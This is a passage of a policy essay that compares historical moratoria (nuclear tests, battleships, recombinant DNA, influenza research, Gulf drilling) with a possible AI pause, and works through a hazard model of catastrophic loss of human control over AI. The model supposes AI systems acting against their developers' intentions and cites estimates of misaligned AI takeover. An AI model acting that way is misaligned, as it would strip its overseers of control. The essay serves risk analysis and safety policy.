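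The moratorium covered only explosions, so both countries could keep designing weapons and building missiles. The table gives American tests from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) and Soviet tests from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The yields come from Norris and Cochran's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, which uses an official Russian list. A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.

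| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | Total Soviet yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 6.2 megatons |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 16.2 megatons |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 86.4 megatons |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 133.8 megatons |
| 1963 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 0.1 megatons |

The American figures leave out a few joint tests with Britain. Including those and one French test, the world total for 1962 was 178, the highest of any year.

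The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. Ogle counts 45 Soviet tests in 65 days, or about two every three days. In 1958 the average had been one every 11 days. The largest bomb had a yield of 50 megatons by the Russian figure and 63 by the American one. Norris and Cochran calculate that the tests in 1961 and 1962 released 77 percent of the energy from all Soviet tests over 41 years.

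At their 1958 rates, the Soviet Union would have carried out 136 tests from 1959 to 1962 and the United States 308. They actually carried out 138 and 106. By this measure, the Soviet Union made up all its missed tests within 16 months of restarting. The United States made up almost none, because after its own restart it tested only slightly faster than it had in 1958.

The 1958 figures are probably too high to be a fair baseline, because both countries knew that a halt might be coming. American tests more than doubled that year. The Soviet Union, which had not tested since March, started again in September, a few weeks before the negotiations. If the baseline is instead the average of 1957 and 1958, the Soviet Union more than made up its missed tests and the United States made up about a quarter of its own. AI developers who knew the start date of a pause might similarly rush to finish training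 runs, which would make the pause look more effective than it was.

### How ready each side was

The United States resumed testing underground in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. This was quick, but officials had told the weapons laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than collecting good measurements. American scientists managed ten tests in the last three and a half months of 1961, about the same rate as in 1957.

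Nevada was able to respond because its contractors still had experienced staff from work on nuclear rockets, civilian uses of nuclear explosions and the detection of underground tests. Much of the construction money had gone into tunnels, but the weapons programme turned out to need deep vertical holes. In August 1961 the site had only four suitable holes, and a planning paper estimated that perhaps four early tests could produce useful data. Special cable took one to three months to arrive, and recent orders had arrived up to four months late.

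Officials could have fixed some of these problems earlier. They avoided drilling holes in August because it would have been embarrassing if the public had found out while American diplomats were still asking for a ban.

Preparation for large tests in the Pacific was much worse. The United States had disbanded the organisation that ran them and dismantled most of the site. It resumed testing there only in April 1962, more than seven months after the Soviet restart. Part of this delay was political. The Atomic Energy Commission had estimated in September 1961 that preparations would take at least three months, but President Kennedy took longer than that to decide whether to test in the atmosphere again.

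The Pacific series also ran late. Kennedy wanted it finished by the end of June, but one high-altitude test, Bluegill, succeeded only on its fourth attempt, in late October. Most of the trouble came from missiles and tracking equipment, so the delay is weak evidence that testers had lost their skills.

Ogle's editors, who finished the book after his death, think the United States was better prepared in late 1961 than it would have been a year or more earlier. The laboratories lost people at the start of the moratorium but later rebuilt their teams, so readiness didn't simply decline with time. The editors credit the recovery to useful side projects, not to planning for a restart.

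Deliberate planning later proved hard to sustain. When the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, the Kennedy administration promised to stay ready to resume them. The Air Force set aside special aircraft and the laboratories took part in exercises, but the programme had effectively ended by 1975. Ten years later, the editors found almost nobody left with relevant experience.

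Much less is known about how the Soviet Union prepared. Ogle's book describes the 1961 series as clearly the result of careful preparation, and Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while negotiating. Some of the necessary parts existed by July, when Khrushchev told an American envoy that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb and already had rockets that could lift it.

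### Weapons that nobody had tested

Both sides resumed testing with designs they had not yet tried. Time's *The Atom*, a news report from the period, put the American total at about 30 untested weapons developed since 1958. Researchers might similarly collect algorithmic ideas during a ban on large training runs.

Most or all of the American designs tested in the Pacific in 1962 performed well, but as underground testing continued, scientists found technical problems in several weapons. Robert Thorn of the Los Alamos laboratory told Congress in 1985 that these problems would have stayed hidden if the moratorium had lasted. A successful first test after a pause therefore does not guarantee that the other ideas stored up during the pause will work.

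The number of tests is also a poor measure of progress. In July 1961 Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, and his colleague Carson Mark expected no great advances from new tests, perhaps a doubling of the yield per pound of the larger weapons. A country could make up all its missed tests and still learn less than from a steady programme, because scientists who fire two bombs every three days have little time to use one test's results in designing the next.

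### The battleship holiday

After the First World War, the United States and Japan both planned to expand their fleets. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Japan's parliament voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships but usually less heavily armoured. The U.S. Navy explains that in the Washington treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy instead agreed on fixed ratios for their tonnage of such ships. They also agreed to stop building these ships for ten years, with some exceptions, and the London treaty of 1930 extended the break to the end of 1936.

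The table shows how many battleships and battlecruisers the three largest naval powers laid down, meaning that they began building the hull.

| Country | 1919–1921 | 1922–1936 | 1937–1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Britain | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Japan | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The United States gave up 13 of its 15 unfinished ships under the treaty and later completed two of them as aircraft carriers. The two British ships from 1922 were an agreed exception to the holiday. Together the three countries laid down seven ships a year before the holiday and between four and five a year after it. They reached the old rate in 1937, when Britain began five ships at once, but did not keep it up.

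The Washington treaty's schedule for replacing old ships is also a better baseline than the rush of 1919 to 1921. Under it, Britain and the United States would each have laid down 15 ships between 1931 and 1939. The London treaty then ruled out the first ten. By the end of 1939, Britain had laid down seven and the United States five. By the end of 1941, the American total was still a third below the 15 allowed by 1939, so the number of ships did not fully catch up.

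Other countries started building earlier. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, reports that Italy laid down two battleships in 1934 and France responded with one in 1935. Germany, which had not signed the Washington treaty, was also building again by then. When a building holiday ends at different times for different countries, those that start late have a reason to hurry.

### Better ships from weaker shipyards

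Naval engineering continued to improve during the holiday. The first American battleships built after it could make about 28 knots, up from about 21 for the last ones built before it, and were only slightly larger. Much of the extra speed came from lighter and more powerful engines. Engineers could try new machinery in smaller warships and add armour to old battleships within the treaty's limits. But this work was often modest. According to *The BNY in the Inter-War Era*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, Congress authorised eight cruisers in the mid-1920s and at first paid for only two.

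Aircraft improved even faster, because they had civilian and military uses that the naval treaties did not restrict. By the Second World War, navies were flying fast monoplanes from aircraft carriers, and carriers had begun to replace battleships as the main weapon at sea. Some of the progress accumulated during the holiday therefore went into carriers, so battleship numbers alone understate how much naval power could grow when battleship construction resumed.

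Heavy industry fared worse. In November 1921 the newspaper report *Down Tools* described alarm on the Clyde, Scotland's main shipbuilding river, when the Admiralty dropped three warships that would have provided three years of work. The shipbuilder Beardmore ordered a steelworks to close within days. Armour makers in Sheffield warned that only constant practice could keep up the quality of their work, and that a long break would leave Britain weak when it had to start again.

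They were largely right. Peebles (1986), in *Warship Building on the Clyde*, blames the lack of naval orders for the financial troubles of the river's warship builders, although only Beardmore failed. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval arms manufacture, reports that skilled workers and equipment were in short supply in 1937, and that large guns and armour plate were particular bottlenecks. Officials hoped to use Beardmore's empty shipyard at Dalmuir, but the book reports that it had been stripped before 1933. Refitting it required machine tools, and there was already a long queue for those.

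Britain began the first of its new battleships in January 1937 and took almost four years to complete it. Good designs were of limited use until factories could make the guns and armour. Similarly, if an AI pause stopped chip orders for several years, researchers might return with better methods but have to wait for chipmakers to rebuild production.

### Stored preparation, new threats and larger budgets

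The speed of the Soviet restart is good evidence that the Soviet Union had prepared during the moratorium. A government can approve a larger budget in a day, but it can't build dozens of bombs and prepare the test sites that quickly. Soviet laboratories may have accumulated designs throughout the moratorium, or the government may have ordered a special effort in the last months. It is unclear which happened, because the official lists give the date of each explosion but not when each bomb was ready.

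Khrushchev told the American envoy that the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure on him to test. Soviet diplomats also complained about France, which had never joined the moratorium and had carried out four tests by April 1961. The stock of unused inputs made the surge in testing possible, but the Berlin crisis probably helped determine its timing.

The record year of 1962 is harder to interpret. Each side was now responding to the other's tests. Kennedy and the British prime minister had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, which gave both sides a reason to finish such tests soon. The United States also switched from occasional test series to year-round testing when it resumed, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

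Test counts from later years help to distinguish a temporary surge from lasting growth. The United States averaged 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, almost three times its average of 16 from 1951 to 1957, which looks like a permanently larger programme. The Soviet Union averaged 16 a year from 1964 to 1970, the same as its total in 1957, which looks more like the release of a backlog followed by a return to normal. But the 1963 treaty moved all testing by both countries underground, so the periods before and after it are not fully comparable.

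For battleships, the threat of war explains most of the growth. *Planning and Profits* attributes Britain's rearmament to events in China and later in Germany and Italy. In 1935 the British government still put economic recovery ahead of arms production, and it overrode many industrial limits only as war approached. The United States built far more aircraft carriers in the 1940s than it would have built in peacetime, with or without the treaties.

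Postponed replacement also contributed. Naval Gazing points out that the existing battleships were nearly 20 years old by the mid-1930s, so navies would have ordered new ones even without a new enemy. Data on total fleet tonnage can't separate these causes, partly because they mix warships with supply ships. Stored progress shows most clearly in the quality of each new ship, since no sudden increase in spending could have produced 15 years of engine development.

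### Unequal readiness and its limits as a guide to AI

By the end of 1958, the United States had carried out 194 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 83. By the end of 1961, the totals were 204 and 142, so the Soviet Union had closed almost half the gap in the four months after it resumed testing. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that an American scientific panel saw the Soviet Union catching up, but it had not overtaken the United States. When the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, the White House had called the American stockpile "wholly adequate", in a statement published by The American Presidency Project.

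A similar difference in readiness could matter more after a late AI pause. In Gan's example of a twelve-month pause that begins at month 15, developers need only 1.6 months after the restart to reach top-expert-dominating AI. The United States took more than four times as long to resume nuclear testing in the Pacific. A developer that had kept its team together, prepared its data and tested its training code could finish before a less prepared rival had properly started, even if both had the same number of chips.

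The test moratorium also shows that the more open side may prepare less. American officials delayed useful work because it would have been visible, while the Soviet Union prepared a huge series of tests without giving clear warning. In an AI pause, companies under close public scrutiny might likewise avoid preparing for the restart, while their rivals' preparations might consist of little more than computer files. How quickly rivals could respond to each other would then depend on what inspectors could see.

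We can't tell from either case how fast AI would progress a few months after a restart. A nuclear test gives scientists information but doesn't add scientists, and a new battleship can't design its successor. The Soviet surge depended on a stock of bombs and a roughly fixed number of people, and Soviet testing stopped again in 1963. Automated researchers could use their first results to make themselves more productive, so the prepared side's advantage could keep growing even after it had used up everything it stored during the pause.

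## Moratoria that ended in lasting rules: genetic engineering, influenza research and offshore drilling

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests as soon as its leaders chose to, but most scientists and companies need someone else's permission to restart after a moratorium. Sometimes that permission comes with new rules. In genetic engineering, influenza research and offshore drilling, such rules kept slowing the work after the moratorium had officially ended. This section covers these three fields because they have good records. They are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often a pause leads to lasting rules.

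### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists found they could join genes from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, met a small group of colleagues, who wrote an open letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off until an international conference could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that the letter appeared on 26 July 1974 and that everyone observed the halt, although many scientists protested.

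According to Time's *Doomsday*, the halt covered only the types of recombinant DNA experiments that Berg's group considered most dangerous, such as those with animal tumour viruses, but AI Impacts overstates it as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. Other recombinant DNA research could continue, as could preparations for commercial use. Stanford filed a patent application on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt, and one of the inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976.

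In February 1975, seven months into the halt, scientists from the world's leading laboratories met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted to replace it with rules for containing experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published formal guidelines in July 1976. Don Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, writes in his memoir that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and so made it harder to find out how risky the experiments were. A pause on AI research could cause the same problem if it stopped the tests that would show when it was safe to resume.

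Regulators took years to loosen the guidelines. In early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was worried that this was happening too slowly. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, attributes much of the delay to the 1976 guidelines in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. They lacked a clear procedure for revision, so any proposed change could look like a violation. Regulators relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 they had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

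Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set the field back by two or three years at most. If the true figure is close to that, the rules delayed the field several times as long as the seven-month halt did. But he took part and admired the committee's work, and he doesn't support his estimate with counts of experiments or publications. As a rough check, Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly were submitting proposals to the committee for large-scale production by 1980 and 1981, so the rules hadn't kept the technique in the laboratory for long.

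The field was too young in 1974 to have an established trend, so nobody can say whether research returned to one. The committee lasted longer than most of its original rules. It began reviewing human gene therapy in the mid-1980s, and when the NIH director tried to abolish it in 1996, the American Society for Microbiology was among those who objected.

### Two pauses in influenza research

In early 2012 a group of influenza researchers agreed to stop studying how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals for 60 days, while governments reviewed the safety of the work. The pause lasted a year. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that 40 of the researchers declared it over on 23 January 2013, when some countries had finished their reviews but others, including the United States and Japan, had not.

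As a result, two laboratories that had stopped for the same reason restarted at different times. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands resumed within about three weeks, with non-NIH money. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin depended on NIH money and had to wait for the agency's new policy. WFIT's *Feds Set New Rules For Controversial Bird Flu Research* (2013) describes the policy, which officials published in February, as a special review with seven criteria. An NIH official thought both studies behind the controversy would have passed the review.

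The second pause began on 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced that the government would stop new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger properties. The pause applied to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to ASPR's official guide, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), disease surveillance, computer modelling and most tests of natural viruses could continue. Officials could also exempt a project if public health or national security urgently required it.

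NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The final number was 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, and officials later exempted 10 of them. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the NIH director, Francis Collins, thought the other 11 were probably obsolete by the end of the pause and would likely have to apply again.

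The government planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months. CIDRAP News' *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that a federal advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished its recommendations in June 2016. The government took another 18 months to turn them into a policy, almost as long as the advisers had taken. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December.

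Even then, each paused project had to pass a new review with eight criteria before it could resume. Cushman (2019), in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study Isn't Going*, reports that Kawaoka's project waited more than a year for its funding. The project was therefore delayed by over four years, although officials had expected the pause to last one year.

ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists all four projects that have gone through this review. Reviewers approved two of the paused projects with changes, and NIH released their funds in 2019. Support for both has since ended. Officials referred the other two projects for review in 2019 and 2024, and reviewers rejected the restricted parts of both. Some of the remaining paused research may have continued in a form that didn't need this review, but the restricted kind didn't surge. NIH has since ordered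 another temporary pause of such projects, according to OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

Researchers accumulated some ideas during the funding pause. Kawaoka's group did related work without live virus, and when the pause ended it planned to propose the experiments this work had suggested. AI researchers could similarly prepare large experiments by running small ones. But the virologists needed permission for each project, so they couldn't try all their ideas at once.

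### The Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The government suspended deepwater drilling on 27 May, according to Resources for the Future's *What Did the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling Moratorium*. It planned a six-month moratorium but lifted it early, on 12 October. Offshore magazine's *Gulf activity picks up the pace post-Macondo* reports that many in the industry expected activity to return quickly to its old level of about 33 deepwater rigs.

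After the offshore drilling moratorium ended, companies had to wait another four and a half months for the first permit, about as long as the moratorium had lasted. The regulator, BOEMRE, issued the permit on 28 February 2011, and it allowed a company only to drill a bypass at an existing well (BOEMRE 2011). BOEMRE approved the first new deepwater exploration plan on 21 March.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared permits for new wells before and after the accident. The monthly rates in the table are calculated from GAO's totals. The middle column starts on the dates new safety requirements took effect, 12 October 2010 for deep water and 8 June 2010 for shallow water.

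| | January 2005 to April 2010 | To May 2011 | June to September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater permits per month | 6.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Median deepwater review | 20 days | 68 days | 32 days |
| Shallow-water permits per month | 17.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Median shallow-water review | 11 days | 28 days | 13.5 days |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the fall, because GAO counted a permit only if the company applied for and received it within the same period. They also leave out permits to revise or extend existing wells. BSEE, which took over the regulator's safety work, counted 165 permits of all kinds for 46 deepwater wells between mid-February 2011 and the day BP, the company behind the spill, received its first new permit.

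The moratorium did not cover shallow-water drilling, yet permits for it fell by almost four fifths. The new safety rules applied there too, and companies and officials both had to learn them. An AI pause that covered only frontier training could also slow work on smaller models if regulators introduced new rules for them at the same time.

Rigs came back faster than new-well permits. In the three months before the moratorium, an average of 42 rigs were working in deep and shallow federal waters off Louisiana. The number fell as low as 11 and averaged about 27 through 2011. Louisiana Department of Natural Resources (2012) reported 41 on 27 April 2012, a year and a half after the moratorium ended. Louisiana Department of Natural Resources' *Louisiana OCS Rig Count at 43* reports the first weekly count above the old average, but notes that drilling had been growing in early 2010. The count was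 therefore still below its pre-moratorium trend.

Deepwater rigs alone may have taken longer to return. API, the oil industry's lobby group, wrote in *Behind the Latest Gulf Rig Count Numbers* (April 2012) that eight returning rigs would bring the number to 29, so only 21 were in the Gulf at the time.

Oil production took the longest to catch up. The next table uses annual figures from *Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Production* (2016), a set of federal statistics.

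| Year | Gulf oil output, million barrels | Compared with 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 570 | 100% |
| 2010 | 567 | 99% |
| 2011 | 482 | 84% |
| 2012 | 465 | 81% |
| 2013 | 459 | 80% |
| 2014 | 510 | 90% |
| 2015 | 553 | 97% |

Oil production hardly fell in the year of the moratorium, because companies could keep pumping from existing wells. It reached its lowest point in 2013, by which time drilling had largely recovered. EIA's *Gulf of Mexico crude oil production, already at annual high* (2017) reports that output did not pass its 2009 record until 2016.

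The moratorium and the permit delays can't explain all of this shortfall in production. Even before the accident, government forecasters expected production to decline slightly, to 1.65 million barrels a day in 2011, according to figures quoted by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. Actual production was about 1.32 million, or 20 percent less. Hart Energy's *GoM Projects Could Help Reverse Production Decline* cites analysts who blamed ageing fields and maintenance as well as reduced drilling. Output had also jumped by 35 percent in 2009, which makes that year a high baseline. In 2014, the fastest year of the recovery, output rose by only 11 percent, far less than the surge the overhang argument predicts.

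### Why activity returned at different speeds

In the table, "reopening" means the day the moratorium officially ended.

| Moratorium | Planned length | Actual length | First restart after reopening | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference | 7 months | Allowed at once, under strict rules | Field set back 2–3 years at most |
| Influenza, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | 3 weeks in the Netherlands, longer in the US | New US pause after 21 months |
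| Influenza funding, 2014 | 12 months | 38 months | More than a year | Two paused projects approved on review |
| Gulf drilling, 2010 | 6 months | 4½ months | 4½ months | Rigs back after 1½ years, oil output after about 6 |

Most of the wait in the Gulf came from approval queues. Companies first had to show that they could contain a blowout, and none did so until mid-February 2011. Officials also had to check wiring and plumbing diagrams for each rig's blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency. GAO found that the government's engineers initially lacked the expertise to do this. They printed the diagrams and traced every line. When they found errors, some companies took up to six months to send corrections.

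Officials returned the average deepwater application 3.5 times during the first months, compared with about 1.6 times before the accident. Companies with incomplete applications went to the back of the queue, according to Hart Energy's *Offshore Drilling Regulation Two Years After Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill*. Reviews then sped up as both sides gained experience. Officials reviewing influenza research, by contrast, had only four projects in total and can hardly have had a backlog, so most of the delay came from writing the policy and making decisions under it.

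The loss of staff explains much less. Before the Gulf moratorium ended, API warned in *Time to Get Back to Work in the Gulf* (2010) that the moratorium could eliminate more than 19,500 jobs. A government report from September 2010, summarised by Reef Relief Founders, found that only about 2,000 rig workers had lost their jobs. Aldy finds in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* that employment and wages even rose in Louisiana's oil-producing districts, where the clean-up created work. In influenza research, NIH let two of the paused projects spend their funding on other experiments, which probably helped the laboratories keep their staff.

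Idle equipment mattered more in the Gulf because its owners could use it elsewhere. API reported that at least five of the 33 deepwater rigs had left or were leaving by October 2010. A rig on another continent can't start drilling in the Gulf as soon as its owner gets a permit. During an AI pause, chips would mostly stay in their data centres, although a developer might still have to take them back from paying customers.

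Demand also differed among the three fields. Oil buyers could turn to other suppliers during the moratorium. Oil & Gas Journal's *Deepwater Gulf of Mexico rebounding from Macondo* attributes low drilling in 2010 and 2011 partly to the weak world economy, so a boom might have brought the rigs back sooner. No customers were waiting for the influenza experiments, whose main American funder was also their regulator. Companies were eager to turn recombinant DNA into products, which probably helped the field grow quickly once the rules loosened. Commercial demand for better AI is much stronger still.

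A wait for approval could make the restart after an AI pause either faster or slower. If chips kept arriving during the wait, it would act as a longer pause. Suppose a twelve-month pause on capability research started at the beginning of an 18-month takeoff period, and developers then waited another four and a half months for permission. In Gan's formula, the residual delay would rise from 5.2 to 7.7 months, but research would restart 2.6 times as fast as before the pause instead of twice as fast. The restart could be slower if officials granted approvals gradually, as they did in the Gulf, where they approved wells a few at a time and activity recovered slowly.

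The NIH rules on recombinant DNA worked partly because the federal government paid for most of the research and could withhold grants from scientists who broke them. Fouchier's quick restart shows that such rules have little force over a laboratory with other funding. AI developers pay for most of their own research, so a regulator would need legal powers over their chips or training runs to enforce new rules after a pause. If one country took longer than another to write its rules, as the United States did after the voluntary influenza pause, its developers could fall much further behind than a virologist would.

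## Whether faster progress after a pause cancels its safety gain

Catch-up cancels a pause's safety gain only if the faster progress adds at least as much danger as the pause removed. It may not add any, because part of the danger from AI grows with how long people live with a risky system, and faster developers spend less time at each stage.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and describes its danger as a hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens if it hasn't already. If the hazards over some period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − exp(−H), so a total of 0.12 means a probability of about 11 percent.

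State hazard is the danger a model poses by existing and being used. It accumulates with each month spent at a capability level, because a model in use for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accumulates with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and notes that others call step hazard "transition risk".

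Suppose a weak model has a state hazard of 0.002 a month and its dangerous successor has one of 0.10. Training the successor adds a step hazard of 0.30. Developers would normally spend four months at the dangerous level before moving on to something safe, but after a twelve-month pause they have enough extra chips to move on in two.

| Path | Hazard while waiting | Hazard at the dangerous level | Step hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
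|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Pause with the weak model | 0.024 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Pause with the dangerous model | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 82% |

Catch-up reduces the risk after both early and late pauses, because it halves the time spent at the dangerous level and does not change the step hazard. The late pause is harmful because people spend twelve extra months with the dangerous model.

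*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time for alignment but also exposes humanity for longer to threats unrelated to AI, such as asteroid strikes. Natural threats hardly matter for a one-year pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that puts the chance of human extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. War and engineered pandemics are a more serious concern, and Gan's model leaves them out.

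### A pause in which safety research achieves nothing

In Gan's scenario, an 18-month takeoff period at full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. This is equivalent to a total hazard of 1.386, split equally between state hazard and step hazard. To isolate the effect of catch-up, Gan considers a case in which safety research produces no useful knowledge.

The model at the start of the takeoff period has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so a twelve-month pause on capability research adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. When the pause ends, developers have more chips and pass through every later capability level faster than they otherwise would have, which reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.201. Even if nobody learns anything during the pause, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

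The table extends this to later starting dates. Gan reports the figures for month 0, and the other rows are calculated from the same equations.

| Pause begins | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 75% |
| Month 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 70% |
| Month 6 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 70% |
| Month 12 | 0.212 | 0.267 | 74% |
| Month 15 | 0.616 | 0.246 | 83% |

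Faster progress after the pause reduces risk by a fairly similar amount in every row, because three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability scale and developers cross that half faster after any of these pauses. However, the risk added during the pause rises more than twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, because the model that people live with during that time becomes more dangerous. The two effects balance for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the overall risk.

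Without growth in compute, this model would have no catch-up, and a pause that taught nobody anything would only add exposure. The extra chips are the only reason such a pause helps, contrary to the usual worry that faster progress afterward cancels the safety gain.

The 75 percent baseline comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and is a judgment, as are most of the other inputs. Gan mentions that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower baseline proportionally shrinks both the risk a pause adds and the risk it removes, so month 12.8 remains the turning point, but a pause can reduce risk by less. With a baseline of 10 percent, the pause at month 0 would reduce the risk to about 8.8 percent.

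The even split between state and step hazard is also an assumption. The pause at month 0 would lower the probability by about ten points instead of 4.7 if all the danger came from time, and would make no difference if it all came from steps.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same accounting to technology as a whole. When the danger at any moment depends only on the technology level A, they write the total as

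total hazard = ∫ (hazard at level A) × (time spent per unit of A) dA

Faster development shortens the time spent at every level, so it can only lower the total hazard or leave the chance of survival at zero. A permanent halt would be the worst choice, because even a small hazard that lasts forever makes catastrophe certain.

By contrast, the total danger from progress doesn't depend on how fast progress happens if each risky experiment is equally dangerous whether it happens alone or alongside others. Under Gan's step hazard, for example, doubling the speed of progress doubles the monthly danger but halves the number of months, so the total stays the same.

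The overhang objection depends on this convenient assumption being false. A passage from a newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), covers that case. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases the danger from progress, so there is a limit to how fast the safest path should go.

Faster AI progress after a pause could plausibly add risk. A developer that trains a much stronger model every month has less time to test each one than a developer that does so twice a year, and may start using the next model before finding the faults in the last. Society also has less time to adapt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because people would not have had the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. Carlsmith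 (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, raises a similar concern, although he supports restraint in principle and wants society to have the option of slowing down.

Gan's scenario can show how strong this effect would have to be to cancel the pause's safety gain. Suppose the monthly danger from steps rises with the square of the speed, and full-speed development still carries a 75 percent risk. Faster catch-up after a twelve-month pause at month 0 would then add about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the net 0.173 the pause saved in the earlier calculation, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 78 percent. The added hazard would equal the saving if danger rose with speed to the power of about 1.6. Nobody knows the true exponent, but people who think each new model needs months of testing should probably assume a high one.

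Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that concern for long-term survival should usually favour faster technological development, partly because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

This is weak evidence against a temporary AI pause. Their basic result concerns speeding up all technologies together, including the ones that make people safer, whereas a pause on capability research can leave safety research running. The difference matters in one of their own examples, where the hazard equals the technology level multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with calendar time t as 1/(1+t)². If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2, and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows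 as (1+t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Going slower can be much safer when safety improves with time and doesn't depend on the technology it protects against.

### What useful safety research adds

Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces the hazard of every later model. The value of one extra month of pause, measured in hazard saved, is

v = mA − w

Here A is all the hazard still to come, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the state hazard of the model that exists during the pause. Pausing for a month is worthwhile if the research removes more hazard than the waiting adds.

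At month 0, A is 1.386. By this approximation, developers who keep giving 5 percent of their compute to safety research remove about 8.6 percent of the later hazard per month, so the month gains 0.119 and loses 0.002. The next table gives the value of a short pause for three uses of the compute. Gan reports most of the top row and the dates in the bottom row, and the rest follows from the formula.

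| Pause begins | All compute serves customers | Usual safety research | Capability compute goes to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.057 | 0.117 | 0.255 |
| Month 6 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.245 |
| Month 12 | 0.035 | 0.088 | 0.211 |
| Month 15 | −0.006 | 0.039 | 0.143 |
| Month 17 | −0.154 | −0.126 | −0.060 |
| Value turns negative | month 14.8 | month 15.9 | month 16.7 |

Even the first column starts above zero, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Developers learn some things by watching how their deployed models behave.

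The value falls in every column as the pause starts later. A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous model, and some of the hazard that the new knowledge could have reduced has already passed. If capability compute goes to safety research, a twelve-month pause starting at month 0 cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. By the same formula, the probability is about 31 percent if the pause starts at month 12 and about 50 percent if it starts at month 15.

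These figures assume no catch-up. After the pause, developers go through the remaining capability levels at the pace they would have kept without it, and they use their extra chips to serve customers rather than to speed up development.

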